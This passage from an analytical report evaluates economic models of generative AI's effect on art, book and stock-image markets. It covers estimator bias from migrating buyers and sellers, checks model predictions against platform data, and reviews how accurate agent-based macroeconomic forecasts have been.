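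### Finding bias when people move between markets

In a simulation, the modeller can also measure the true effect by rerunning every market without AI. Let $T$ be AI's true effect on the open markets and $C$ its effect on the banned ones. The estimator gives $T - C$ instead of $T$.

Sellers who move into the banned markets make the estimated loss too large, but buyers who move can make it too small or too large. Suppose AI reduces human sales by 30 in the open markets. If some buyers of branded pictures switch to AI pictures, and branded sales fall by 10, the estimated loss is only 20. If buyers instead leave the cluttered open markets and raise branded sales by 5, the estimated loss is 35. The modeller can vary how readily buyers and sellers move to see how large the error becomes. Nobody knows how many really moved, so this gives a range of possible errors rather than a correction.

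A modeller can also use simulated data to test proposed corrections. Goldberg and Lam say they gave more weight to branded markets that were unlike the open ones, since fewer people should move between them. However, their printed procedure calculates the cosine between two markets' images, which is higher when the images are more alike, and gives higher values more weight. Taken literally, this favours the most similar markets, the opposite of what they intended. They call the quantity a distance, so this may be a slip in the notation. Running the actual code on simulated data would show whether the correction brings the estimate closer to the true effect.

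Goldberg and Lam simulate a market with 5,000 potential sellers and 4,500 buyers to illustrate their theory rather than to test the estimator.

### Comparing the 2026 model with real markets

Nobody has tested Zhang and Zhang's model this way, but its static results can be compared with the market studies. Besides the studies of book and stock-image data, these include *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (2023), which also used difference-in-differences to study a Chinese platform where customers commission artwork.

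That paper reports a 64% fall in prices, but this appears to be a misreading of its own regression. The coefficients for price, orders and revenue are −0.643, 1.21 and 0.567. Revenue is price times quantity, so if all three are changes in logarithms, the third should equal the sum of the first two, which it does exactly. Converted from logarithms to percentages, prices fell by 47%, orders rose by 235% and revenue rose by 76%.

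| Quantity | Zhang and Zhang's model | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of purchases | 73% | Books: about 20% by mid-2026. Stock images: perhaps 60% |
| Human sales | −11% | Stock images: −28% |
| Human revenue | −23% | No matching figure |
| Total purchases | +235% | Stock images: +82%. Commissions: +235% |
| Average price | −42% | Stock images: fixed. Commissions: −47% |
| Total spending | +93% | Commissions: +76% |
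| Concentration of sales (0 to 1) | +0.129 | Stock images: −0.004, not clearly different from zero |
| Revenue per human work | Not calculated | Books: fell in seven of eight genres |

In both the model and the stock-image data, AI takes a substantial share of purchases, the market grows and human sales fall. This match is only modest support for the model, because almost any model in which AI work is a cheap or attractive substitute for human work would produce the same three results.

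The model and the image platform's data differ on market concentration. In the model, a few sellers come to dominate, largely because only three AI models sell AI work. On the platform, many separate artists sell AI images, so AI could take a large share of sales without making the whole market more concentrated. Concentration did rise among sellers of non-AI images, by about 0.054. The structural assumption about who sells AI work probably affects simulated concentration more than any parameter does.

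**Size.** Prices, orders and revenue on the Chinese platform all changed by about as much as they did in the model. These count as only two separate matches, since revenue follows from price and quantity. Zhang and Zhang don't mention using that platform to choose their parameters, which makes the match more impressive. But purchases on the stock-image platform grew by only about a third as much, and a model compared with enough markets is likely to match one by chance.

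The model predicts an 11% fall in human sales, less than half the 28% fall in stock-image sales that Goldberg estimates. Its 23% fall in human revenue is closer to Goldberg's figure but isn't comparable, because it includes a 14% price drop and the image platform's price never changed.

At the platform's fixed price, the model's printed utility equation predicts that AI images won't sell, but in reality they sold well. The equation gives human work a quality of 1 and AI work a quality of 0.65, and clutter reduces the appeal of both equally, so every buyer prefers human work when prices are the same. The equation needs to include some reason for buyers to prefer an AI image, such as a better match to what a particular buyer is looking for. The program's settings include a measure of technical quality, on which AI scores higher, and this may already provide such a reason.

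The model's 73% and the books' 20% aren't comparable. The 73% describes a market that has finished adjusting, while AI's share of book sales was still rising in 2026. The 20% also excludes every book published before 2023 and books with a little AI text, which had about another 19%. In the model, AI work costs 45% less than human work, but the book data imply that books with substantial AI text sold for only about 8% less per copy than books with none, so readers had less reason to switch.

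The 60% AI share of stock image sales is a rough calculation from Goldberg's estimates. If total sales rise from 100 to 182 and non-AI sales fall to 72, AI images account for the other 110, or 60%. The same calculation with the 2025 estimates implies that 63% of new images were AI-made, but Goldberg and Lam's direct count was 36%. The estimates are averages over markets of very different sizes, and the count may include months before AI images were allowed, so neither is a reliable measure of AI's share of sales.

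Total human revenue from books can't be compared either, because the sample leaves out older books. Revenue per book can't be compared because the model's static results don't include the number of human works.

Zhang and Zhang's agent-based simulation ends with AI at about 84% of the market, compared with 73% in their static model. Human creators almost disappear between periods 40 and 60, but Zhang and Zhang don't state how long a period is, and they would have to before anyone could test this prediction. If a period is a week, the collapse should have happened 9 to 14 months after AI arrived, and nothing like it happened on the image platform. If a period is a month and AI arrived at the end of 2022, the collapse would run from about spring 2026 to late 2027, which the book data barely reach.

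### The forecasting record

Researchers have tested agent-based models much more as forecasts of whole economies. In the largest comparison, *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model*, Wiese, Kaszowska-Mojsa and colleagues (2024) simulated 38 rich and middle-income countries, with one agent for every 1,000 real people or firms. They fitted seven parameters to data from 1990 to early 2013, then made forecasts from 20 starting dates between 2013 and 2017.

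One comparison was with the earlier model built for Austria, which they ran for all 38 countries. The other was with a simple *autoregression*, which predicts each quarter's growth from the previous quarter's. The table shows each agent-based model's improvement over the autoregression, so a negative number means the autoregression did better.

| Quantity | Earlier model: 1 quarter | 1 year | 3 years | Wiese and colleagues: 1 quarter | 1 year | 3 years |
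|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | −3% | −9% | −10% | 41% | 43% | 62% |
| Inflation | −2% | 2% | 2% | 44% | 50% | 63% |
| Household consumption | −12% | −19% | −22% | 60% | 38% | 44% |
| Government consumption | 1% | −1% | 0% | 73% | 59% | 45% |
| Investment | 30% | 28% | 31% | 62% | 57% | 58% |

The earlier model clearly beat the autoregression only for investment. The new model beat it in every comparison in the table, and beat the earlier model overall in 33 of the 38 countries.

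The size of these improvements is less certain. Wiese and colleagues scored single simulated paths instead of the average of many, which penalises random variation. If unpredictable events typically move growth by 1, a smooth forecast has an error of about 1, while a path with its own random shocks of the same size has an error of $\sqrt{2}$, or 1.41. The smooth forecast looks 29% better but contains no more information. If the autoregression's paths included such shocks, as the mention of 1,000 trajectories suggests, the new model could owe part of its lead to the fact that its paths varied less. If they didn't, the scoring favoured the autoregression and the new model's result is stronger than it looks.

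A second comparison, using *Bayes factors*, was closer. Bayes factors compare how probable the real data were under each model before fitting. About 65% of them favoured the new model over the earlier one. Wiese and colleagues think their choice of prior probably made this test harder for their own model. They also chose the seven parameters for their influence on forecasting performance. If they measured that influence on the test years, the test data weren't entirely new.

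Other results are mixed. The earlier model was competitive with equilibrium models at forecasting Austria's economy, but equilibrium models have been no more accurate than simple benchmarks beyond one quarter, according to *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (2026).

*The Free-Market Algorithm* (2026) tests a model of Austria that predicts next year's GDP from a table of what each industry buys from the others, with no fitted parameters. The errors below are average misses in percentage points of GDP growth.

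| Forecaster | Years without a crisis | All nine years |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-based model | 0.42 | 1.22 |
| WIFO, an Austrian research institute | 0.48 | 0.91 |
| European Commission | 0.72 | 1.15 |

The agent-based model was the most accurate in ordinary years but the least accurate overall. If two of the nine years were crisis years, its average error in those two years was about 4.0 points, compared with 2.4 for WIFO.

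### Ordinary years and new technology

Most of the tests by Wiese and colleagues also cover ordinary years, when the economy changes little from one year to the next and a model can do well by extending recent trends. Only the longest forecasts from 2017 reach the pandemic, and a few very bad forecasts barely affect a median error.

Their model may rely heavily on this. Each firm predicts demand for its product as

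$$\text{expected demand} = (1+g_s)(1+\phi\, g_f)\times\text{last quarter's demand},$$

where $g_s$ is a growth forecast for the firm's whole sector, $g_f$ is the firm's own growth forecast, and $\phi$ determines whether the firm uses its own forecast. The best fit set $\phi$ to zero in all 38 countries. Firms therefore plan around a forecast for their sector based on past data. That works while the past is a good guide, but if AI halved the demand for illustrators next year, the sector forecast would contain no sign of it.

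The 2020 forecast of Britain's lockdown recession shows that an agent-based model can handle a sudden shock. But as Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona explain, the modellers fed in the restrictions that the government had placed on each industry. The model predicted only how the damage would spread from those restrictions. For AI, the initial shock is itself uncertain, because nobody knows which kinds of work buyers will accept from AI next year, at what price, or how many people will start selling it.

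A better test would use a market that AI is about to enter. If the image platform lifted its ban on AI pictures of brands, modellers could fit their simulations to the open markets and publish predictions for the 395 branded ones before the first AI image appeared there. They could then check whether those predictions were more accurate than a simple baseline, which assumes that branded markets will change by the same percentages as the open markets did.
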